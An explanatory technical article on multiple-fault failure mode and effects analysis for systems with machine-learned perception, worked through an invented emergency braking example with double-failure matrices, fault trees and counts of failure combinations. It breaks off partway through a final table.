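# Double-failure matrices and the growth of combinations in multiple-fault FMEA of systems with machine learning

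## What does a failure mode and effects analysis examine?

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) during design to work out what happens to a product when one of its parts fails. They list the parts and the ways each can fail, then trace each failure to its effect on the whole product. If an effect is bad enough, they change the design. The US armed forces had a version for ships by 1974 and a general one in the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers mostly cite as MIL-STD-1629A. The car industry and hospitals use related procedures today.

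Analysts normally consider one failure at a time. This works poorly for designs with a backup, which tend to fail through combinations of failures, such as the main part and its backup, or a part and the alarm that should have reported it. Multiple-fault FMEA extends the method to pairs and larger groups of failures. This is harder when the system contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, because a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, for example, can be wrong even when nothing in it is broken.

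### The running example

An invented emergency braking system for a car has five components:

- a camera detector, a learned component that reports obstacles from camera images;
- a radar detector, also learned, that reports obstacles from radar echoes;
- a fusion unit, which orders braking if either detector reports an obstacle;
- a monitor, which warns the driver when the two detectors persistently disagree;
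- a brake actuator, which applies the brakes when the fusion unit orders it.

The last three are conventional engineering. The driver's own brake pedal works separately and lies outside the analysis.

### One row, from left to right

The analyst fills in a worksheet with one row per failure mode. A failure mode is one way a component can fail, such as "no output" or "output too late". Here are two rows for the braking system.

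| Component | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Severity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake actuator | No force when ordered to brake | Brakes stay released | Car does not brake for the obstacle | I (catastrophic) | None until the system next orders braking |
| Camera detector (learned) | Misses a pedestrian in view | Camera output reads "clear road" | None: the radar report still triggers braking | IV (minor) | None: the disagreement is too brief for the monitor |

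The analyst can find failure modes by using a short list of prompts from the 1980 standard: the part operates too early, fails to operate when it should, works intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output, or gives degraded output. The local effect is what the failure does to the component itself. The system effect (the standard's term is "end effect") is what it does to the whole system. In a large system, the analyst also records the effects at the levels in between.

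Severity grades the worst consequence of a failure. The Department of Defense scale runs from Category I, death or loss of the whole system, down to Category IV, which involves only unscheduled repair. The direction of the numbering varies between documents. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA guide, makes I negligible and IV catastrophic. Car engineers often score from 1 to 10 instead. *Combining functional and structural reasoning for safety analysis of electrical designs* (Price, Snooke and colleagues, 1997) describes the routine for car wiring. The analyst supposes that each wire in turn is broken, shorted to ground or shorted to the battery, then multiplies scores for severity, frequency of occurrence and difficulty of detection into a single risk number.

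"Detection" has two meanings in FMEA. In MIL-STD-1629A, it is how an operator notices a failure while the equipment is in use. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Failure Mode, Effects Analysis* (2005), whose rating tables suit the car industry, it is the chance that design reviews and tests catch the problem before the product reaches a customer. The difference matters for combined failures because a fault can rate well in the second sense and still go unnoticed in a car for years. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) partly addresses this for cars with a supplementary analysis of monitoring and system response. The table above uses the operator's meaning.

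### What counts as a failure of a learned component

The actuator row would have looked familiar in 1980. The camera row would not, since MIL-STD-1629A excludes software altogether.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argued that learned components need no new kind of failure analysis because they always fail as ordinary software can, by giving an incorrect output for some input. Some of their faults, such as a badly chosen training set, are peculiar to machine learning, but on this argument such faults can only raise the error rate.

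This seems right as a classification but too coarse for a worksheet, where each row needs one definite effect. "Incorrect output" has many. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies FMEA to a sign classifier and gives the example of a 60 km/h limit read as 120, which could lead to dangerous speeding. Reading 120 as 60 would slow the car down, so it needs its own row and severity. The camera detector also needs at least two rows. If it misses a real obstacle, the radar can still detect it. If it reports an obstacle that does not exist, the car brakes unnecessarily, and no other component can prevent this because the fusion unit acts on a report from either sensor.

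Causes belong in a separate column from failure modes. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) fits a learned model into a simplified hospital FMEA by reducing the causes of a faulty prediction to hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists a much wider range of causes in what it calls AI-FMEA, including label noise, drifting data, miscalibration and unclear escalation paths among staff, and pairs them with observable signals and controls. Most of these are reasons why a detector might miss a pedestrian. Listing each as its own failure mode would lengthen the worksheet without adding any new effects on the car.

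### Failure rates and the vocabulary of ISO 26262

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Engineers measure the rates of electronic parts in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. A part rated at 100 FIT fails on average once in ten million hours, so if a million cars each have one and drive 400 hours a year, about 40 of these parts will fail each year. The analyst then splits the part's rate among its failure modes. Learned components fit this scheme badly, because their errors depend more on what is in front of the sensor than on hours of use. The hospital FMEA scores occurrence as a percentage instead, from under 0.01% to over 5%.

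ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It starts from safety goals, such as "the car brakes for an obstacle in its path", and assigns each an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (least strict) to D (strictest). A safety mechanism is a technical measure that detects faults or controls their effects. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one for learned components, a runtime monitor that detects a silent failure and puts the system into a safe state. The monitor in the braking example is weaker because it only warns the driver.

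A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places AI models under ISO/PAS 8800 and the complete vehicle function and its non-AI elements under ISO 26262. The networks inside the two detectors therefore fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the actuator under ISO 26262, although a single braking failure can involve both the networks and the actuator.

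### Fault trees run the other way

FMEA is a bottom-up method that starts from a broken part and traces the consequences. In fault tree analysis, which is top-down, the analyst picks an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works back through its immediate causes until reaching failures that need no further breakdown. OR and AND gates join the causes. An OR gate passes the fault upward if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur.

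Take "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" as the top event, and leave out the fusion unit to keep the tree to three basic events:

**no braking = actuator fails OR (camera misses AND radar misses)**

Three events can combine in eight ways, counting the case where nothing fails. Five of the eight produce the top event: the actuator alone, the actuator with the camera, the actuator with the radar, the camera with the radar, and all three together. Each of those five is a cut set, a set of failures sufficient for the top event. Three of the five include failures that the top event does not need. If the actuator has failed, for example, the top event occurs whether or not the camera also missed the pedestrian. Removing the unneeded failures leaves two minimal cut sets, {actuator} and {camera, radar}.

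The second of these is a danger that the worksheet did not show. The camera's miss had no system effect and the mildest severity, and a row for the radar's miss would look just as harmless, but when both happen together the car drives at a pedestrian without braking. Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures*, describe an abstract system in which two failures, C and D, have no effect alone but bring the system down as a pair, so an ordinary FMEA would show no effect for either. Their software builds the trees and extracts such sets automatically.

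Fault trees can also miss failures, because each tree covers only the top event that somebody has named. A tree for "no braking" leaves out phantom obstacles. Braking for a phantom obstacle needs a separate tree, in which an OR gate joins the two detectors because a false detection by either is enough to cause the event. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that fault trees require predefined hazards and that FMEA may miss interactions between failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using both methods, the fault tree for focus and the bottom-up search for breadth.

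### Why analysts settled on single failures

The most obvious reason for examining failures one at a time is the labour that combinations would require. Price (1997) reports on a car's exterior lighting circuit with 90 components and 214 single failures, for which an FMEA by hand might take several weeks. Those failures form 22,791 pairs. If the single failures took three weeks, the pairs would take about six years at the same pace. Price's program analysed the single failures in about a minute, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle.

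Reading time still limits the analysis of multiple failures. Price and Taylor (2002) point out in *Automated multiple failure FMEA* that even if a computer wrote the full report on every combination of failures, engineers could not practically read, understand and act on it.

Another reason to leave out double failures is that they are usually improbable. If two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances, which is usually tiny. In an example from the NASA handbook, two amplifiers run in parallel, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Ninety per cent of failures are "open", which is harmless while the other amplifier works; the analyst treats the rest as fatal to the system. The fatal single failures add up to a probability of 2 in 10,000. The chance that both amplifiers fail open is 0.0009 squared, or about 8 in 10 million, which is some 250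 times smaller, so ignoring it barely changes the total. But if the designers then eliminate the fatal single failures, which is the purpose of the analysis, all the remaining risk comes from the double failure that was ignored.

A pair of failures can never be more likely than either of its own members, but it can easily be more likely than some other, rarer failure. Price's stronger version of the assumption, "No pair of failures is more likely than any single failure," is therefore false if read literally. Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 100, independently, and the actuator fails once in a million braking orders. Both detectors then miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as the actuator fails. The foreword to the NASA handbook also warns that accidents built from several "high-probability and nearly benign events" are often a greater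 threat to safety than the rare single catastrophe. Learned components seem a natural source of such events because their error rates are far above those of good hardware.

### What the 1980 standard required

MIL-STD-1629A follows the usual convention of treating each failure as "the only failure in the system", but it makes an exception for failures that nobody can detect. For these, the analyst must also examine "the effects of a second failure" that could combine with the first into a catastrophic or critical condition. The NASA handbook states that FMEAs do not consider combinations of faults, which is a fair description of common practice but does not match the text of the standard.

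For a safety device or a backup, the standard also requires the analyst to assume the conditions that created the need for it. For example, a safety device's failure may be catastrophic only if the main function also exceeds the limit that the device guards. The analyst must mark end effects that result from such double failures on the worksheet. The single-failure convention therefore had a formal exception in 1980, which depended on whether anyone would notice the first failure. ISO 26262 includes a related concept, latent faults.

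In the braking system, the rule applies to the camera's miss because nobody notices it. The analyst adds a radar miss as a second failure and finds that the car does not brake, which raises the severity of the entry from minor to catastrophic.

The monitor is a harder case because a collision takes three failures. If the monitor has failed so that it can never give a warning, the car behaves as before and the driver cannot tell, so the rule applies again. If the radar detector has also failed, the car still brakes using the camera's reports alone, but the driver does not know that the backup is gone. The collision happens only with a third failure, a missed pedestrian. The Department of Defense text covers this case, because its next sentence calls for identifying "passive and multiple failures" that may be catastrophic or critical, and sets no limit on how many failures to combine.

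## How is a double-failure matrix built and read?

A double-failure matrix uses the same failure modes as both rows and columns, so every pair has its own cell. A worksheet with one row per failure mode has no obvious place for these pairs. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) worked through an example in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Stamatelatos and colleagues reused it for NASA two decades later. Both teams thought the matrix was feasible only for small systems.

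### A fuel system with four valves

In their example, fuel flows to a motor through two parallel pipes, each with a block valve followed by a control valve. Each of the four valves can stick open or closed, which makes eight failure modes. Losing fuel when the motor needs it is catastrophic, and being unable to shut off the flow is critical, one severity level lower. No single stuck valve causes either outcome, but one valve stuck closed in each pipe stops the fuel, and two valves stuck open in the same pipe prevent shutoff.

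Each cell holds a severity category. On the diagonal, where a failure mode is paired with itself, the analysts recorded how many second failures would be dangerous. A block valve stuck closed gets "Two Ways" because either valve in the other pipe could complete the blockage. A block valve stuck open gets "One Way".

The categories come from NERVA, a US nuclear rocket project. Its engineers split the "marginal" grade into IIA, where a second fault would make the situation critical, and IIB, where it would make it catastrophic. A further grade, IIC, covered failures whose effect depends on circumstances, such as losing all of a site's backup power while the outside supply still works. The camera's missed pedestrian, which an ordinary worksheet grades as minor, would be a IIB on this scale, which seems to reflect the danger much better.

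Vesely and colleagues used the diagonal to compare designs. They counted eight ways of reaching catastrophe in the original layout. Adding a fifth valve, in a pipe linking the two lines, cut that to four and left the ways of reaching a critical state unchanged. These totals count each pair twice, so there are actually four catastrophic pairs in the original layout and two in the new one. The improvement also depends on the new valve working. If the block valve in one line and the control valve in the other both stick closed, fuel can still cross through the link unless the link valve has stuck closed too. The matrix has no cell for this combination of three failures.

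Cells can also record something other than severity. *Failure Mode Modular De-Composition* (Clark, 2013) lists what the electronics in a safety-critical temperature sensor circuit would read after each pair of failures. The circuit has three resistors in a row between a 5-volt supply and ground, and the middle one is the sensor. Any single resistor failing open or short pushes a reading out of its valid range, where software can catch it, and so do eleven of the twelve possible double failures. The exception is both outer resistors failing open. If one were still intact, it would tie the measuring points to 5 volts or to zero, which are both out of range. With both open, nothing fixes the voltage, so the reading could be anything, including a believable temperature. Clark expected that it would probably drift to an extreme in practice, but a safety analysis cannot rely on that.

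### Building the matrix

The procedure has six steps.

1. List the failure modes with the effect of each one alone, and give each a row and a column.
2. Strike out the diagonal. The valve analysts kept it for single failures, but a normal FMEA already covers those.
3. Strike out one half, because camera-with-radar is the same pair as radar-with-camera. With *n* failure modes, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 cells remain.
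4. Strike out impossible pairs, such as a valve stuck both open and closed. This takes the valve matrix from 28 cells to 24.
5. Fix the operating condition.
6. For each remaining cell, trace what the system does with both failures present, record the effect and its severity, and compare it with the two single effects.

For the braking system, suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a dry road in daylight. A pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead and the driver does not brake. A system with no faults reacts in 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 3 metres. It then slows the car at 8 m/s², and the car travels another 6.25 metres before stopping 4.75 metres from the pedestrian.

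The matrix uses five failure modes. Two of them are lasting detector failures, unlike the single missed pedestrian in the earlier worksheet. If one detector has failed, the two detectors' outputs differ at every pedestrian, and a working monitor eventually warns the driver. "Marginal" here means a degraded stop that still avoids hitting the pedestrian.

| Failure mode | Effect when nothing else has failed | Severity |
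|---|---|---|
| Camera reports no pedestrians | Normal stop on the radar's report; monitor eventually warns the driver | Minor |
| Radar reports no pedestrians | Normal stop on the camera's report; monitor eventually warns the driver | Minor |
| Fusion output late (by 0.4 s) | Stop with 0.75 m to spare | Marginal |
| Monitor silently stopped | Normal stop; no warning of any later disagreement | Minor |
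| Brake force reduced (5 m/s² instead of 8) | Stop with 1 m to spare | Marginal |

Five failure modes give ten cells:

| | Camera reports no pedestrians | Radar reports no pedestrians | Fusion output late | Monitor silently stopped | Brake force reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera reports no pedestrians** | – | No braking, no warning: catastrophic | Stop with 0.75 m to spare: marginal | Normal stop, camera fault unnoticed: minor | Stop with 1 m to spare: marginal |
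| **Radar reports no pedestrians** | – | – | Stop with 0.75 m to spare: marginal | Normal stop, radar fault unnoticed: minor | Stop with 1 m to spare: marginal |
| **Fusion output late** | – | – | – | Stop with 0.75 m to spare: marginal | Collision at about 20 km/h: catastrophic |
| **Monitor silently stopped** | – | – | – | – | Stop with 1 m to spare: marginal |
| **Brake force reduced** | – | – | – | – | – |

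Comparing each cell with its two single effects sorts the pairs into four kinds:

| Kind of interaction | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No new effect | Stopped monitor with late fusion; stopped monitor with weak brakes |
| The worse of the two single effects | Either detector with late fusion; either detector with weak brakes |
| An effect worse than either | Camera with radar; late fusion with weak brakes |
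| One failure hiding the other | Either detector with the stopped monitor |

A pair has no new effect when its failures affect different functions. The monitor only compares the detectors, so stopping it does not change a late braking order, and the two single effects occur together. In the next group, both failures affect braking, and the more severe one determines how the car stops.

The four "worse of the two" cells rest on the assumption that both detectors report a pedestrian at the same moment. If the radar normally reports 0.1 seconds after the camera, losing the camera makes the car travel one metre further before it stops. That failure is harmless alone, but a late fusion output leaves only 0.75 metres to spare, so the two failures together cause a collision.

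### Three cells in detail

**Both detectors report no pedestrians.** Their output is the same as on an empty road, so the fusion unit has no report to act on and the monitor detects no disagreement. If the camera failed weeks before the radar, the monitor would have had time to warn the driver. The radar's failure would then end the disagreement, and a badly designed monitor might cancel its warning just as the system lost its last working detector.

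Late fusion and weak brakes both reduce the same 4.75-metre margin. Late fusion takes 4 metres and weak brakes take 3.75, so the car still stops in time with either failure alone. Together they take 7.75 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h.

This result applies to one operating condition. With the pedestrian 18 metres away, the car stops in time despite both failures. At 12 metres, either failure alone causes a collision, so an ordinary FMEA would have found both. A collision requires both failures only at distances in between, so an analyst who chooses the distance carelessly can miss the combined effect by setting it too short or too long.

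In the cell for a camera failure with a stopped monitor, the car still stops normally, as in the earlier case of a failed monitor and radar, but a further radar failure would be catastrophic. The same is true after a camera failure alone, but the stopped monitor lengthens the exposure because the camera may stay dead until somebody inspects it or the radar fails. A rating of "minor" alone hides this, so a note in the NERVA style would be more useful: minor now, catastrophic if the radar fails.

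### What a cell cannot hold

A cell does not record the order in which the two failures occur, even though the order can change the effect. If the camera fails first, the driver may already have seen a warning before the monitor fails, but if the monitor fails first, the driver gets no warning. Walker and colleagues' software analyses sequences as well as combinations, so it can distinguish these cases.

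The matrix also omits the duration of each failure. The effect in the camera-radar cell occurs only if both detectors are blind when the pedestrian appears. If low sun blinds the camera for two seconds and spray blinds the radar for two seconds a minute later, both failures have occurred, but they don't overlap, so they don't produce that effect.

The outcome depends on how much force the brakes lose, which the label "brake force reduced" does not specify. In the fixed condition, the brakes alone can lose about 43 per cent of their force before the car hits the pedestrian. When the fusion output is also late, the limit falls to about 11 per cent. An analyst who tests the pair at one level of brake loss learns little about the other levels, but splitting the failure mode into several levels adds rows and columns to the matrix.

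Combinations of three failures need a separate table. Five failure modes form ten pairs and ten triples. One of the triples, camera with monitor and radar, causes an accident by adding one more failure to the pair in the harmless-looking cell. The next section covers realistic systems, which have far more than five failure modes.

### Rating a combination

To rank pairs of failures by risk priority number (the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores), engineers need these three scores for each pair. Calculating them from the single failures' existing scores would save a lot of work.

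The braking matrix shows that the severity scores of two single failures are not enough to calculate the severity of the pair. The camera and radar failures are each minor but catastrophic together, while the camera failure and the stopped monitor are each minor and stay minor together. Detection scores have the same problem. In Clark's circuit, two faults that are each easy to detect can form a pair that nobody can detect. A person or program therefore has to trace each pair separately.

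Pickard, Muller and Bertsche (2005), in *Multiple failure mode and effects analysis*, proposed a way to assess several failures together. Xiao and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple failure modes analysis and weighted risk priority number evaluation in FMEA*, called the method useful but objected that it did not indicate which failures to consider or how to combine them. They addressed this with minimal cut sets. They also multiplied the risk priority number by a weight for the importance of each failure's cause within the system.

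Cut sets are a sensible way to choose pairs, but they favour accidents over hidden faults. For "no braking", camera-with-radar is a cut set and camera-with-monitor is not, so the second pair would drop out of the ranking. In *An integrated FTA FMEA model for risk analysis of engineering systems*, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) also objected that Xiao and colleagues gave all minimal cut sets equal importance, which made severity the same for every component, and in effect scored only occurrence.

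Shafiee and colleagues based their own weight on Birnbaum's measure of importance, which is how much the probability of system failure rises when a component goes from certainly working to certainly failed. The measure is sound, but it combines badly with scores from 1 to 10. With the earlier figures of 1 in 100 for each detector's independent misses and one in a million for the actuator's failures, the actuator's Birnbaum importance is almost 1 and the camera's is about 0.01. If these values were the weights, and severity and detection scores were equal, the actuator would rank about ten times higher than the camera even if the actuator had the lowest occurrence score and the camera the highest. Yet the two detectors together cause a hundred times as many braking failures as the actuator. The ranking is wrong because the occurrence scale reduces a ten-thousandfold difference in frequency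 to a factor of ten at most.

In *An Approach for Assessing Risk of Common Cause Failures in Critical Infrastructures*, Brezhnev (2012) extended the analysis to control systems in nuclear plants, where 450 of about 3,000 recorded failures were multiple failures. Brezhnev ranks the damage from each combination as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) at four levels, from the functional unit up to the whole system, then adds the ranks and combines the total with a frequency. Looking at several levels is helpful, but adding the ranks can understate damage to the whole system. A combination with low damage at the three lower levels and high damage to the whole system scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6, while one with medium damage at the lower levels and low damage to the whole system scores 7 and so ranks as worse. Learned components could easily produce the first pattern, because a detector can miss a pedestrian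 even when no part of it is broken.

Brezhnev also ranks groups of components by the total criticality of their single failures. The two detectors would rank near the bottom because each one's failure is minor on its own.

The underlying problem is that multiplying such scores may not mean anything. The scores are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one failure scores 9 for severity and 2 for occurrence, and another scores 4 and 5, with equal detection scores. The products of severity and occurrence are 18 and 20, so the second failure ranks higher. Now relabel severity level 4 as 3.5, which preserves the order of the levels. The second product falls to 17.5 and the ranking reverses, though neither failure has changed.

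Moghrani, Aoulmi and Attia (2023) list further defects of the risk priority number. Different sets of scores can give the same number. For example, a severity of 10 with scores of 2 and 3 gives 60, as does a severity of 2 with scores of 5 and 6. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible.

Using the product to roughly order a long list for discussion may do little harm, but it is a poor basis for deciding which combinations are safe to ignore. It is better to assign each pair a severity category based on its traced effect, then compare pairs within each category by estimated probability.

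## How fast does the number of combinations grow?

The braking matrix had five failure modes and ten cells. Real worksheets can have hundreds of rows, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rows.

Striking out the diagonal and one half of the matrix left this many pairs among *N* failure modes:

**pairs = N(N − 1) / 2**

For larger groups, start by counting sequences. Picking *k* failure modes one after another gives N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1) sequences. Each group appears in every possible order, which is k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 times, so dividing by k! leaves the number of groups. Mathematicians call this the binomial coefficient:

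**groups of k = N! / (k! (N − k)!)**

| Failure modes | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 | 487,635 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 41,417,124,750 |

In a long list, doubling the number of failure modes makes about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples.

These figures don't account for the order in which failures happen, which can change the effect. In an example from Walker and colleagues, a switch that starts a standby unit does harm only if it breaks before the primary unit fails. Counting every order doubles the number of pairs, to 999,000 for 1,000 failure modes, and multiplies the number of triples by six. Their method also allows for simultaneous failures, which can happen when one event causes them, so each pair has three cases and each triple has thirteen.

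Operating conditions multiply the count again. In the braking matrix, moving the pedestrian a few metres changed whether a pair of failures caused a collision, so each combination needs a cell for every setting of the conditions. If condition 1 has L₁ levels, condition 2 has L₂ and so on:

**cells = combinations × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₘ**

The product is an upper limit because some settings cannot occur, such as snowfall at 30 °C. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), two factors with three levels each and two with two levels each make 36 settings, and constraints rule out two of those settings.

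### The braking system, counted

Suppose each of the five components has four failure modes. That makes 20 failure modes and 190 pairs. Thirty of these pairs combine two failure modes of the same component. Analysts often leave such pairs out because, for example, a valve cannot stick open and closed at once. The other 160 pairs combine failure modes of different components.

Four failure modes are too few for a learned detector. A detector can miss an object, report a ghost (an object that isn't there), give the wrong class or position, report late, or attach the wrong confidence to a correct report. That makes six error types, the same number as in TIDE, an established scheme that *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes. If the detectors recognise pedestrians, cyclists, cars and lorries, and each error type needs its own row for each class, each detector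 has 24 failure modes.

The cross-component pairs are now:

- camera with radar: 24 × 24 = 576
- either detector with a conventional component: 48 × 12 = 576
- two conventional components: 3 × 4 × 4 = 48

The total is 1,200, and all but 48 of these pairs involve a detector.

Adding five conditions (light, rain, speed, distance to the obstacle and slope of the road) at three levels each gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations of conditions, so the matrix grows to 291,600 cells. At five minutes a cell, which is optimistic if each one needs its own stopping-distance calculation, the work takes 24,300 hours, or about 14 years for one person working 1,700 hours a year.

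The five components yield 9,280 groups of three failures, each in a different component, and 2,255,040 cells once the conditions are included. Working through them at the same pace would take about 110 years.

### Two errors in one detector

The count of 1,200 assumes that a component fails in only one way at a time. That assumption is wrong for a learned detector, which reports on many objects at once and can be wrong about several of them. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), which used an image generator to search for rare perception failures, shows an image in which the detector mistook a car for a truck and also reported an aeroplane that was not there.

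Some pairs of errors exclude each other. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) builds a fault tree for an emergency braking system in which falsely confirming a sign and failing to confirm it are mutually exclusive. This is reasonable for a single sign, but when two pedestrians and a car are in view, the camera can miss one pedestrian, report the other late and report a second car that isn't there.

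The combined effect can also differ from both single effects. A missed pedestrian is harmless while the radar works, and a ghost car causes needless braking. If the ghost car appears in front of the missed pedestrian, the real car brakes for the ghost and stops in time. If the ghost appears in the next lane, a system that also steers might swerve away from it towards the pedestrian.

Restoring the same-component pairs raises the number of pairs from 1,200 to 1,770 and the number of cells from 291,600 to 430,110. The new count is still slightly off, because it includes some impossible pairs among the 18 restored for conventional components and omits the 48 diagonal cells of the two detectors. Those cells describe real events, since a detector can miss two pedestrians at once.

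### The analyst's bins set the length of the list

A broken wire is a discrete event that an analyst can list directly, but most perception errors vary by degree. A position can be wrong by any distance, and a report can be late by any amount of time. The analyst has to divide these ranges into bins, and each bin becomes a failure mode.

The placement of the cuts can even determine which type of error is recorded. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026), a detection matched to a real object changes from a position error to a ghost when its position is wrong by more than 5 metres. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the reported outline of an object overlaps the true one. It counts no overlap as a miss, and some overlap below a chosen threshold as a position error.

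The duration of a failure also has to be divided into bins. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that keeps a record of objects between camera frames. It loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash with the stopped car ahead. In that system, "misses a car" therefore covers at least three failure modes: missing it for up to eight consecutive frames, for nine to thirteen, and for fourteen or more.

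These choices greatly change the total. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) needs only two classes of perception error, missed detections and measurement noise. If each braking detector had only those two failure modes, the system would have 100 cross-component pairs. If the analyst split each of the 24 modes into three bins, it would have 6,960. Because the same car can produce either total, a claim to have examined "all pairs" means little without the list of failure modes.

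Coarse bins are cheaper, but they can hide the dangerous part of a range. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a self-driving car crossing a junction and altered what its perception system told its control system. Turning the perceived scene by some angle multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.5 on average. That average covers very different results:

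| Injected error | Collision odds relative to normal runs |
|---|---|
| Scene turned 25° left | 0.81 (no significant change) |
| Scene turned 5° right | 1.28 (no significant change) |
| Scene turned 10° right | 4.14 |
| Scene turned 25° right | 7.23 |
| Information about 0.29 s late | 0.65 (no significant change) |
| Information about 0.58 s late | 3.00 |

A single row for "scene turned" would have hidden the fact that one direction was harmless and the other dangerous. The researchers think the difference between left and right comes from the junction's layout, such as the direction of traffic. If so, bins that suit one junction may not suit another, and no list of failure modes will suit every road.

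### Conditions change the error rates too

For conventional parts, an operating condition matters mainly because it changes the effect of a failure. For example, weak brakes are more dangerous at high speed. Heat and vibration also change hardware failure rates, but engineers can often average them over a typical car's life. A learned detector's error rate, by contrast, can change from one street to the next.

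*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows how the effect of a perception error changes with traffic conditions. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a simulated highway, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. In stop-and-go traffic, missed detections caused fewer collisions but many near misses. The gap shrank below one metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, against 2.3 per cent normally. The same error would probably deserve different severity ratings in the two settings.

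*Taming Silent Failures* shows this change in rate with a pedestrian detector that failed its safety requirement in 31 of 100 simulated runs. In one failure the pedestrian was partly hidden, and in another the car had turned a corner into low sun. An average miss rate would be too low for those situations and too high for a clear road at noon.

If each of the 48 detector errors has its own rate in each of the 243 settings, the analyst needs 48 × 243 = 11,664 rates. The analyst also needs to know how often the two detectors err together, which can't be calculated from the separate rates alone.

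Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be equal for all samples within a class. The principle is sound, but Wiesbrock concedes that reaching this point systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, and recommends dividing as finely as one can. Finer division greatly enlarges a double-failure matrix. Giving the five conditions four levels instead of three raises the number of settings from 243 to 1,024, and the 1,200 pairs would then fill 1,228,800 cells.

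Equal failure rates within a class would still not guarantee equal effects. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives each malfunction its own hazard region within the range of conditions, and calls for tests at both edges of every bin. Edge tests can still miss an interaction. A collision requires both late fusion and weak brakes only at distances between about 13 and 17 metres, so tests at the edges of a bin from 10 to 20 metres would miss it. The paper also calls for tests at any "safety-relevant kinks" within a bin, but the analyst would need to know where the kinks were to test them.

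A cell may also need more than one test. Nascimento and colleagues ran each of their 200 error conditions about 50 times because random sensor errors made the outcome vary between runs. Even if none of 50 runs ends in a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Yet 50 runs for each of the braking system's 291,600 cells would require 14.58 million simulations.

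### What retraining does to the list

Engineers can usually reuse an FMEA as long as the design stays the same, but a learned detector may get a new version every few months. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats retraining as a repair and says that evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer be valid, so engineers must retest the affected parts.

Retraining the network does not necessarily invalidate the whole matrix. If "camera misses a pedestrian" still means the same thing, its effect in combination with weak brakes is also the same. However, the error rates may be out of date, and so may any decision to leave out a pair because it was too rare.

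The list of failure modes can change. If new versions of both detectors also recognise animals, each detector has 30 failure modes instead of 24, and the number of cross-component pairs rises from 1,200 to 1,668. With the same 243 settings, the extra class adds 113,724 cells.

A different type of model may need a different list. *Drive-P2D* (2026) tests vision-language models, which use images and text to reason about a driving scene in words. Its error types include faulty reasoning from a correct perception and over-reliance on either the image or the text. Neither matches any of the six detector errors used here, so anyone replacing a detector with such a model would have to write new rows before counting pairs.

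### Repeating the count with published lists

Published lists of perception errors vary widely in length. Guo and colleagues start with three types: missed objects, wrong positions and additional objects. They study cars that share sensor data with other cars or roadside units, so they divide each type by whether sharing spoiled a correct perception or failed to fix a wrong one, which gives six types.

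Nascimento and colleagues also have six error types, which their choices of angle, delay and target vehicle expand to 20 variants. Testing each variant at five probabilities and with two patterns of persistence gives the 200 conditions. They injected one type at a time and left combinations to future work. The 20 variants form 161 pairs, excluding pairs with two angles or two delays. If each error in a pair kept its own probability and persistence, there would be 16,100 conditions and, at 50 runs each, 805,000 simulations, compared with about 10,000 for the single errors.

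The longest list comes from Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their software can add 94 faults to recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and 26 for radar. These form 4,371 pairs, of which 2,875 involve two different types of sensor.

The braking system has no lidar, so it would use 41 camera faults and 26 radar faults. Adding the 12 failure modes of the conventional components gives:

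| Version of the list | Cross-component pairs | Cells with 243 settings |
|---|---|---|
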